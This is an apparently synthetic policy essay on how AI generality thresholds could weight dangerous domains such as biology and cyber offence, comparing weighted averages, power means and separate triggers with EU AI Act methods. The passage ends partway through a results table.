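# Weighting dangerous domains in measures of AI generality

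## What a breadth threshold counts and why some domains might count for more

A breadth threshold is a rule that takes effect once an AI system is competent across enough domains. Proposals that include such a rule would restrict or forbid systems that can do nearly everything a person can, while leaving developers free to build specialised AI and general assistants of modest ability. To enforce the rule, a regulator has to choose a list of domains, test the system in each, and turn the results into a yes or a no. The regulator could use a breadth count, which is the number of domains in which the system reaches a set level of competence, with each domain counting once. Another option is a breadth score, which combines the results across domains into a single number, most simply by averaging them.

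Breadth measures treat all domains alike unless someone decides otherwise, but some domains could do far more harm than others. A system that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is more worrying than one that writes perfect French. Four domains are often proposed for special treatment: biology, cyber offence (attacking computers and networks), persuasion, and research on AI itself. A legislator could give these domains more weight in the measure or set a separate threshold for each, and the same system can fall under the law with one approach but not the other.

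### Why limits on AI need a test of generality

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets out one such proposal in detail. He wants governments to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its full form would perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and to encourage what he calls Tool AI instead. In his account the most acute danger comes from three properties in combination:

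- Autonomy is independence of action. A strongly autonomous system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight.
- Generality is breadth. A strongly general system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is competence. A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

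A self-driving car is autonomous, and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, is intelligent in this sense, but neither is general. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is general, but by Aguirre's tests it is neither autonomous nor expert. A machine with all three properties could replace people instead of assisting them. The writer Benjamin Todd makes a similar distinction in *Do we already have AGI?*, where he argues that an AI with narrower abilities than a person's remains a tool, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can could act as an independent agent.

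Aguirre's rules are stricter for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. A system strong in one faces no requirements during training, but may need a safety case (a documented argument that it is safe enough) before release. If a system is strong in two, its developer must register the training with a national authority and later submit to independent audits. If it is strong in all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. Aguirre would also prohibit any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) or more than 10^20 FLOP per second to run, until an international agreement lifts the limit.

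Much therefore depends on whether a system counts as general, but Aguirre's test for generality is a description with examples, without a list of domains or a passing score. The EU AI Act also makes legal duties depend on whether a model shows significant generality. Anyone who wants to limit AI to tools has to decide how broad a system can be.

### A measure that counts every domain equally

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical measure of AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, "to prioritize breadth", and a score of 100% signifies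 AGI.

| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

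These scores are now out of date. In 2026, Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to score higher, especially on memory, when run inside software that lets it work as an agent, but he doubted it would reach 100%.

None of the ten domains is a dangerous one. Biology counts only as part of general knowledge, where it shares the 2 points for natural science with physics and chemistry. A test of how fast a system can draw circles with a mouse is worth 1 point, half as much as all of natural science. GPT-4 had earned both natural science points by 2023, so a later model could not raise its total by learning more about viruses. Persuasion has no test of its own, although a related skill, theory of mind (working out what other people believe), is worth 2 points. Cyber offence and AI research do not appear.

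Hendrycks and colleagues chose this scope to measure core cognitive abilities rather than specialised know-how, and they define several dangerous kinds of system separately. Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Cyberwarfare AI can design and carry out multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure. Recursive AI can run the whole of AI research and development without human input. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. They do not define a similar system for persuasion.

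They also accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and they warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% overall and zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile of scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, takes the objection further. Under equal weights, a system that scores 90% on speed gets 9 points even if it retains nothing from one session to the next, and Reynolds does not regard a failure of memory as equivalent to a failure of speed. This argument concerns what general intelligence consists of, whereas the case for counting biology more heavily rests on harm. There is no reason to expect a ranking of domains by harm to match a ranking by importance to intelligence.

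A newer framework from Google DeepMind gives no overall score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. One of their landmarks is a system above the human median in all ten. Used as a legal threshold, that would be a breadth count requiring ten out of ten, so excellent reasoning could not make up for poor attention. This framework also leaves out the dangerous domains, and Burnell and colleagues caution that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

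### The narrow expert, and three designs

Suppose a regulator scores systems from 0 to 100 in ten domains, one of which is biology, and restricts any system whose average reaches 40. System A, an expert in virology, scores 95 in biology and 20 in every other domain, for an average of 27.5. System B scores 50 in every domain, so its average is 50. The rule restricts B, which is not an expert in any domain, but not A. A breadth count with a pass mark of 50 gives the same result, since A passes in one domain and B passes in all ten.

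Real systems come close to this. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, an earlier assessment by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 of 57 state-of-the-art biological tools "Red", for high concern about misuse, and another 15 "Amber". Some of the Red tools predict mutations that could help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. These tools would presumably score close to zero on conversation or planning. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some AI biological tools could advance the scientific frontier, a different danger from a chatbot that helps novices, and that they will probably need their own policy response.

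Aguirre's scheme has the same problem. An expert virology system that is narrow and only answers questions is strong only in intelligence, so it falls in the lowest tier that carries any requirements. Its developer could also cite either its narrowness or its passivity to claim exemption from strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Aguirre concedes in a footnote that such a system "should probably go in a higher tier".

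Three designs could deal with the problem.

A *risk-weighted breadth score* is still a single number, but it multiplies each domain's score by a risk weight, which is larger for domains where competence could cause greater harm. If s is the system's score in a domain and w is that domain's weight, the total is the sum of w × s over all domains, divided by the sum of the weights. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary average. A weighted score still permits compensation, in which strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another, so System A's poor results elsewhere continue to offset its alarming result in biology.

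*Separate domain triggers* replace the total with thresholds in individual domains. Meeting any one of them brings the rule into force, whatever the system scores elsewhere. A trigger at 80 in biology would cover System A, but triggers at 80 in all ten domains would still not cover System B.

A *breadth threshold combined with triggers* applies the rule to any system that crosses the threshold or meets a trigger, so it would cover both A and B. Aguirre's tiers and the footnote on virology together form a rough version of this approach.

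Whether to keep a measure of breadth depends partly on how fully people can list the dangers in advance. Aguirre stresses that general systems are unpredictable in scope, noting that GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text and it acquired many abilities they neither predicted nor intended. A set of triggers covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, but a trigger does show what to fix. If a model sets off a biology trigger, its developer knows to work on refusals of biological requests and on protecting the model from theft. A total score of 60 doesn't show this.

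### The domains usually singled out

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives reasons for choosing particular domains, where the AI companies had mostly just published lists. A tripwire capability, in his usage, is one that should oblige a developer to have strong safeguards in place, and to delay if they are not ready. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He proposes six:

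- advising a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- raising the chemical or biological weapons programmes of moderately resourced states to the level of a well-funded team of top experts;
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the leading intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities;
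- greatly increasing the effect that professional persuaders achieve per dollar;
- doing the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly accelerating progress in AI.

To qualify, a capability had to fit a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who could use an AI system to cause which harm, and how. It also had to be testable, be possible fairly soon, and require safeguards that are hard to build. The potential damage had to be large. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

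Karnofsky's case is stronger for some of the four domains than for others. For biology, he points to the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars. For cyber offence, he uses the NotPetya attack of 2017, which cost about $10 billion, and he thinks the argument is probably weaker than for some of the other risks. For persuasion, he finds the harm of a manipulated election hard to quantify and accepts that the best response to a persuasive model may sometimes be to let everyone use it. He includes AI research because automating it could bring on the dangers in every other domain sooner. The leading teams had at most a few hundred researchers each in 2024, and a model able to stand in for them could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands. He also uses AI research as an early warning of research ability in areas such as robotics and surveillance, which have no tripwire of their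 own, so a domain's absence from his list does not mean he considers it safe.

Many lists name the same four domains, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists are not all independent. Karnofsky took his categories largely from earlier proposals and refined them in conversation with company staff, government AI safety institutes and specialists. Most of those proposals were company policies that did not explain their method.

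### Capability, uplift and risk

A domain score measures capability, which is what the system can do under test, such as answer difficult questions about virology. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Karnofsky describes an experiment to measure it, in which researchers would give capable people without expertise a harmless laboratory task about as hard as making a weapon. Some would have the model and the rest only search engines and textbooks, and the researchers would compare how often each group succeeds. A model could answer every question correctly and still produce little uplift, because guiding an amateur through the work takes much more than answering questions.

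*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Risk depends on capability, but also on how many people want to misuse a system, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that turns out to be very good at fraud. Banks might strengthen their defences after the first incidents, which would remove much of the danger without changing what the model can do.

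Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is something a model can do that calls for extra safeguards. A risk threshold limits how much harm is acceptable. For instance, a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are more principled, but in 2024 Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide much by themselves. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

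They argue that risk estimates can use the same unit in every domain, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, while capability thresholds set without such estimates may unintentionally allow very different levels of risk, for example by being strict in persuasion and lax in autonomy. This matters for the choice between weights and triggers. Someone who proposes to count biology three times as heavily as law is making a claim about relative risk and needs comparable estimates for both domains to support it, whereas a trigger in biology needs an estimate only for biology.

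## The arithmetic of weights and separate triggers

A weighted breadth score is easiest to work with if every domain score runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, because the total then runs from 0 to 1 as well:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

As before, s is a domain's score, w is its weight and n is the number of domains. The rule restricts any system whose total reaches a threshold, T. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains and gives biology, cyber offence, persuasion and AI research a weight of 0.2 each. The other six, which include coding and law, share the remaining 0.2, so each gets about 0.033, a sixth of the weight of biology.

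Governments and international bodies use such formulas to rank countries and universities, so statisticians have studied them closely. They call the result a composite indicator. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes weights as value judgements and notes that equal weights are also a choice. Grouping can also make weights unequal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability and divides the other half equally between four kinds of reasoning, so sensorimotor ability counts four times as much as verbal reasoning. The paper bases that choice on the body's role in human cognition, not on danger.

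### Compensation and the choice of average

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) explain in *Ratings and rankings* that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is an exchange rate, the amount of one variable that makes up for a unit of the other. Most people read a weight as a measure of importance instead. In the ten-domain example, a rise of 0.1 in biology adds 0.02 to the total, and a fall of 0.6 in law cancels it. A developer could therefore train a model to know more about viruses and keep it under the threshold by making it worse at law.

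Other averages allow less compensation. The OECD handbook compares a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to a country with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts the common averages into one family. To calculate a member of the family, raise each score to a power p, average the results and take the pth root. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores drag down even further. For very large negative values of p, only the lowest score matters. Fourati wants a stricter test of general intelligence, on the view that brilliance in some faculties should not hide the absence of others,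 and so uses values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% on the arithmetic mean to 16% on the geometric and 0% on the harmonic, mainly because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. (Even the 16% depends on a tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zero, since a single true zero makes a geometric mean zero.)

Lowering p makes a rule about danger worse. The next table applies several rules to the two systems from the previous section, with all ten domains weighted equally. System A scores 0.95 in biology and 0.20 in each of the other nine domains. System B scores 0.50 in all ten.

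| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Power mean with p = 4 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Breadth count, pass mark 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The averages that penalise low scores most heavily also give a narrow expert the lowest total, so a restriction triggered by that total is least likely to apply to it. According to the OECD handbook, a geometric mean gives countries a greater incentive than an arithmetic mean to improve their worst scores. But a company that wants to avoid a restriction has an incentive to keep one score low, and could hold its model's total near zero by leaving out one faculty, such as long-term memory.

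A breadth count doesn't let a very high score in one domain make up for a failure in another, but it discards information. With a pass mark of 0.50, scores of 0.51 and 0.95 in biology count the same.

Separate domain triggers are at the opposite end of the power-mean family from Fourati's stricter measures. If every domain has the same trigger, the rule depends only on the system's highest score, which is the limit of the power mean as p approaches infinity. If the triggers differ, the regulator divides each score by that domain's trigger and restricts the system if any result reaches 1. Scores in different domains never offset each other, so making a model worse at law does not help it avoid restriction under a biology trigger.

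### How much weight a domain needs

For an expert virology system to reach the threshold T on its biology score alone, a regulator would have to give biology a weight w of at least T. A system that scores s in biology and zero everywhere else has a total of w × s. Since s cannot exceed 1, the total cannot exceed w.

Now suppose each of k domains should have this power. Each needs a weight of at least T, so together they need at least k × T. All the weights add up to 1, so k × T can be at most 1 and T can be at most 1/k.

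With four dangerous domains, the highest possible threshold, T, is 0.25. In the ten-domain example, the four each have a weight of 0.2, so T can be no higher than 0.2. But because the weights add up to 1, a system that scores 0.2 in every domain also has a total of 0.2. The rule would therefore restrict both a system with a perfect score in virology and a system that is poor at everything. GPT-4 already scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure in 2023, although that measure uses different domains.

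Raising the threshold to 0.5 would spare weak general systems, but a perfect score in biology would still contribute only 0.2. The virology system would need another 0.3 from the remaining domains, which have a combined weight of 0.8, so it would have to average 0.375 across them. With a threshold above 0.5, at most one domain can trigger the rule on its own, and it must hold more than half of the total weight.

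The limit is tighter if a domain score below 1 should be enough to trip the rule. For a score of 0.8 to trip it on its own, the domain's weight must be at least T/0.8. With four such domains, the threshold T can be at most 0.2, and at that threshold each domain needs a weight of 0.25. This leaves no weight for the other six domains, so the overall score no longer measures breadth.

But narrow systems usually score above zero in other domains, which helps them reach the threshold. With T at 0.4, System A trips the rule if w × 0.95 + (1 − w) × 0.20 is at least 0.4, so the biology weight w must be at least about 0.27. A regulator could give three domains that much weight but not four, because four would need 1.07 in total and the weights add up to 1. Letting them add up to more than 1 doesn't help, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same number leaves every decision unchanged.

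The limit of 1/k applies to weighted arithmetic means of raw scores. A regulator can avoid it and still use a single overall score, for example by raising p, the exponent of the power mean. With p at 4, a perfect score in one domain of weight 0.2 produces a total of at least about 0.67 (the fourth root of 0.2), while a system that scores 0.2 everywhere gets 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 would separate them.

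Another way is to convert each score to 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure before applying the weights. Suppose the pass mark is 0.8 in the four dangerous domains and 0.5 in the six ordinary ones. The system that scores 0.2 everywhere now has a total of zero. With T at 0.2, the rule restricts any system that passes in one dangerous domain or in all six ordinary ones. This is a version of the mixed design, a breadth threshold combined with triggers, written as a sum. But the weights only encode a list of conditions, which a developer or a judge would find easier to follow if the statute stated them in words.

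Separate triggers can, however, produce false alarms that averages mostly avoid. Test results are noisy, and an either-or rule gives a harmless model several chances to set off a trigger by accident. If each of four tests gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In an average, errors in different domains partly cancel. A regulator can reduce the problem by testing more carefully near the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cyber trigger for which the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. A model meets it only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above the threshold.

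### Double counting

The effective weights can also differ from the stated weights. When two domains measure the same ability, that ability counts twice. The OECD handbook gives the simplest case, in which two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ are perfectly correlated, so the one thing they both measure has a weight of w₁ + w₂.

In the ten-domain example, coding has a weight of 0.033 and cyber offence has 0.2. If both scores depended entirely on programming skill, that skill would have an effective weight of 0.233, which is more than biology's 0.2.

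Real overlaps are partial. To calculate an ability's effective weight, estimate how much each domain score rises when the ability rises by one unit, multiply by the domain's weight, and add up the results. Suppose a one-unit rise in programming skill raises the coding score by 1, the cyber offence score by 0.6 and the AI research score by 0.7. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Then:

effective weight = (0.033 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.293

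The regulator assigned 3% of the total weight to coding, but programming skill ended up with 29%. With the threshold T at 0.2, a system that could only program would trigger the rule.

Often nobody knows how much each score depends on a shared ability, but evaluators can estimate each domain's influence from the scores of many systems. Psychometricians define a domain's effective weight as the covariance between its weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. The three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. Publications therefore have an effective weight of 23% instead of 33%, while teaching and administration have 39% each. Paruolo and colleagues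 prefer another measure, the squared correlation between a variable and the total, which makes teaching nearly three times as influential as publications. In an index that weights biology, coding and cyber offence equally, biology would lose influence in the same way if coding and cyber offence correlated with each other but not with biology.

The spread of the scores matters as well as their correlation. In another version of the example, the three scores are uncorrelated, but the variance of publications is seven times that of each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the total, and teaching and administration for 11% each. Likewise, if every AI system scored 0.9 on a persuasion test, the test would add the same amount to every total and couldn't distinguish between the systems, however large its weight.

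Paruolo and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in published rankings. The 2009 edition of the United Nations' Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income per person a weight of 33%. The four components correlated so strongly, at 0.70 to 0.81, that all had roughly equal influence on the result, and the weights were "little more than cosmetic". Paruolo and colleagues often could not correct the weights, because in four of the five indices they tried, giving each component its stated importance required at least one negative weight. With a negative weight in a breadth score, a system would become less likely to face restrictions as it improved in that domain.

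These statistics describe how the members of a group differ. A particular system's total depends only on its own scores, so correlations don't change it. But if the domain scores of AI systems rise and fall together, almost any set of weights will pick out nearly the same systems. The weights then change the outcome mainly for systems with uneven scores, such as a virology tool, and the 1/k limit makes a weighted average a poor way to catch those.

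The usual remedies for double counting are to drop one of two correlated domains or to reduce the weight of both. The OECD handbook warns against doing either automatically. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they might measure different aspects of adopting the technology. Coding and cyber offence might likewise measure different things despite being correlated. Coding may also be a hidden proxy, an ordinary-looking ability that predicts or supplies competence in a dangerous domain, and a regulator might want to give it extra influence for that reason. It would be better to decide this openly than to let it happen through overlapping tests. Paruolo and colleagues suggest publishing each variable's actual influence, trying several sets of weights to find the one closest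 to the intended importance, or abandoning linear averages.

An either-or rule doesn't double-count correlated skills. A system that meets both a coding trigger and a cyber trigger faces the same restriction as a system that meets only one. The correlation between coding and cyber skills may make one of the triggers redundant, but it doesn't give programming skill any extra influence over a system's result in biology.

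### Harms that need several abilities

Separate triggers can miss a system that is dangerous because it is fairly good at several things but not good enough at any one of them to meet a trigger. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make this point about risk assessment in general: a capability that is below the level of concern alone may be above it in combination with another.

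*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that shows how this could happen. A cybercrime group tricks staff at a large American company with carefully targeted emails, installs malware on its systems, and moves through the network to steal data or demand a ransom. The emails require persuasion, the malware requires coding, and the last stage requires cyber offence. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

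Professional forecasters put the chance of success at the malware stage at 25% without AI. If the chances at the email and network stages are 40% and 50%, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. An AI system that raises each chance by half, to 37.5%, 60% and 75%, more than triples the overall chance, to about 17%.

System C scores 0.6 in persuasion, coding and cyber offence and zero elsewhere. The weighted score has an advantage here, because triggers set at 0.8 miss System C but a weighted rule with T at 0.2 catches it. Its weighted total in the ten-domain example is 0.12 + 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.26.

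The weighted score flags System C for the wrong reason. System D, which scores 0.6 in persuasion, coding and biology and zero in cyber offence, also totals 0.26, but it can't help with the last stage of the attack. A sum measures how much ability a system has, but not whether its abilities work together. According to the OECD handbook, adding indicators assumes that there are no synergies or conflicts between them. The handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, in which laboratory experiments found that sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harmed plant growth much more than the sum of their separate effects.

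If a harm requires several abilities at once, the natural test is a product or a joint condition. A regulator could add a trigger for any system that scores at least 0.5 in each of persuasion, coding and cyber offence. This would catch System C but leave System D to a separate trigger for the combinations that matter in biology. A product for the three abilities would do much the same, but it should multiply the chances of success with the AI system's help rather than the raw scores, because people can supply an ability that the system lacks. If the system scores zero in coding, a competent criminal still has the original 25% chance at the malware stage.

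Fourati's strict averages are useful within a single threat model. Every stage has to succeed, so the weakest ability limits the danger and it makes sense to use the lowest relevant score. Harm can come through any one threat model, so the rule across threat models should use the highest result. A statute could combine both rules by listing several sets of conditions and restricting any system that meets every condition in at least one set.

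Joint conditions still cover only the combinations someone has thought of. Ten domains produce 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and no regulator will develop a threat model for each. An ordinary breadth count offers some protection against the combinations nobody has listed, because a system that is competent in nearly every domain has nearly every combination of abilities. This is a good reason to keep a breadth threshold alongside the triggers, but a much weaker reason to add risk weights, since nobody knows which of the unlisted combinations deserve them.

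### What a risk weight would have to mean

Another argument for adding is that harms from different sources add up. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected annual harm from each route of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and sum the results over all routes. A system that adds $0.8 billion of expected harm in each of four domains would stay below triggers set at $1 billion per domain, even though it adds $3.2 billion in total.

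This sum adds up harms, but a breadth score adds up test results. For the two to agree, each domain's test score would have to convert into harm at a fixed rate, which would be the domain's risk weight. Risk weights of 0.2 for biology and 0.033 for law would mean that an extra point in biology causes about six times as much expected harm as an extra point in law, at every level of ability. If harm doesn't rise linearly with the score, no single weight can be right across the whole range of scores.

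Long chains of steps are one reason to expect a curve. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps and the system has the same chance of completing each one. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time at 90% reliability per step, 19% at 95%, and 52% at 98%. The last three-point gain in reliability adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success, about twice the 16 added by the five-point gain before it.

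Anterola and colleagues report a similar pattern on a real test, a simulated attack on a corporate network that also has 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, averaged 11 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16, but neither ever finished the attack. Two models from April 2026 both averaged 22 steps, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 attempts out of 10 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 out of 10. With so few attempts, some of the difference between these two could be luck, since 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Even so, completed attacks appeared only when the average rose from 16 steps to 22, a gain just one step larger than the one between the Opus models. Anterola and colleagues treat the first completed attack as a change of regime and place the lowest of their proposed cyber triggers there.

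Expert judgements also suggest a curve. In the study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, cybersecurity experts used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to estimate the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with a model that could solve each task but nothing harder. The fastest human teams had needed between 7 minutes and five and a half hours on these tasks. The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Several said the two hardest tasks were at a different level of difficulty. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely, so the estimates are rough. Models have since reached about 93% on Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator because it no longer distinguishes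 between strong models.

In their later methodology, Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask experts for estimates at about five capability levels for each part of a risk model, then fill in the values between them instead of assuming a constant rate. The curve must eventually flatten because a probability cannot exceed 1. A domain's true risk weight could therefore be close to zero at low scores, large in the middle and small again near the top.

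The conversion rate also depends on factors that a test of the model cannot measure, such as how the developer releases it. Anterola and colleagues calculate that the same model causes more expected harm if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that define the model, which allow anyone to run and modify it) than if it is available only through a monitored service. Using illustrative values, they estimate that keeping the expected harm from a model with strong cyber abilities below $1 billion a year would require cutting access to about 1.5% of ordinary public access. A fixed risk weight for cyber offence would assume that every model is released in the same way.

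Comparing domains is harder still. Anterola and colleagues apply their method to three areas and get a different kind of result in each. For cyber offence, they estimate harm in dollars, with wide uncertainty. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a number. For AI research, they don't estimate harm, because automated research could worsen many risks without following any particular route. They instead propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. These results share no common unit that could be used to calculate how many points of cyber offence equal one point of biology.

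A regulator could ask experts to set the weights. The OECD handbook describes a method in which each expert divides 100 points between the indicators, and warns that experts may give more points to problems they think governments have neglected. The choice of method can also change the results. In an index of countries' technological achievement, South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights based on experts' comparisons of pairs of indicators. Even if experts mean their weights as ratings of importance, once the weighted scores are added together, the weights determine how large a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another.

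A more defensible way to produce a single number would be to convert each score into expected harm, using a separate curve for each domain, and add up the harms. This would account for the changing rate and catch the system that adds $0.8 billion in each of four domains, but it would need a credible curve for every domain, including biology and AI research. A trigger needs only one point on one curve, the score at which the danger becomes unacceptable, and a regulator can sometimes choose that point without estimating harm in dollars. Anterola and colleagues justify their lowest cyber trigger by the change from no completed attacks to some, and say the trigger would stand even if their estimates of harm changed.

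## Three European methods tried on real models

The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to generality, so applying the Act requires a way to measure generality. In October 2025 the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), released six studies by outside experts that it expected to inform policy. Three of them bear directly on how to combine domains. None states the Commission's position.

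### What the Act requires of a threshold

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act places extra duties on a smaller class, systemic-risk models. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

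Before designating a model, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*. They cover the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the types of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of end users. The annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a passing score. Its only reference to biology is to biological sequences, as an example of a type of input or output.

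Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage that guides how courts and officials read the law, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". One number may not be able to predict all three. The virology system from the earlier examples has little generality but could pose a large risk, so a measure that closely tracks one will be inaccurate for the other.

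The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify models as general-purpose by training compute and type of output, without testing their abilities. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an earlier working paper set the compute threshold at 10^22 FLOP. A model that generates only protein sequences would not qualify, however much compute its training took.

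### Demand levels in four domains

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose measuring generality directly. They start from 14 cognitive abilities and keep four: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. None of the four is dangerous in itself. The ten they leave out include planning, which matters for a long cyberattack, and modelling other minds, which matters for persuasion. They accept that another selection could be defensible.

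They reject the usual practice of averaging a model's accuracy over several benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess succeeds. Their alternative is a procedure called ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels:

1. A language model reads each of more than 16,000 questions from existing tests and, following a written rubric, rates how much of each ability the question demands. A question might demand a lot of reasoning but very little searching.
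2. To test one ability at a given level, the evaluator takes the questions at that level and discards any that demand a higher level of another ability. A wrong answer is then more likely to reflect the ability under test.
3. The model's score for the ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

Burden and colleagues also want to calibrate the levels on people, so that level 3 means a question that about 1 person in 1,000 can answer. This gets impractical near the top of the scale, since confirming that only about 1 person in 100,000 can answer a question would take roughly 100,000 volunteers. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions and recruiting experts for the hardest ones.

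A scale of this kind could be useful for a domain trigger. If a regulator set a biology trigger at a level of demand instead of a percentage on a particular test, the regulator could replace questions that models had mastered and keep the same legal standard.

To get from four scores to a decision, Burden and colleagues try the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. They also try a pass/fail rule, which is a breadth count. They applied all of these to 15 language models, including the following six:

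| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
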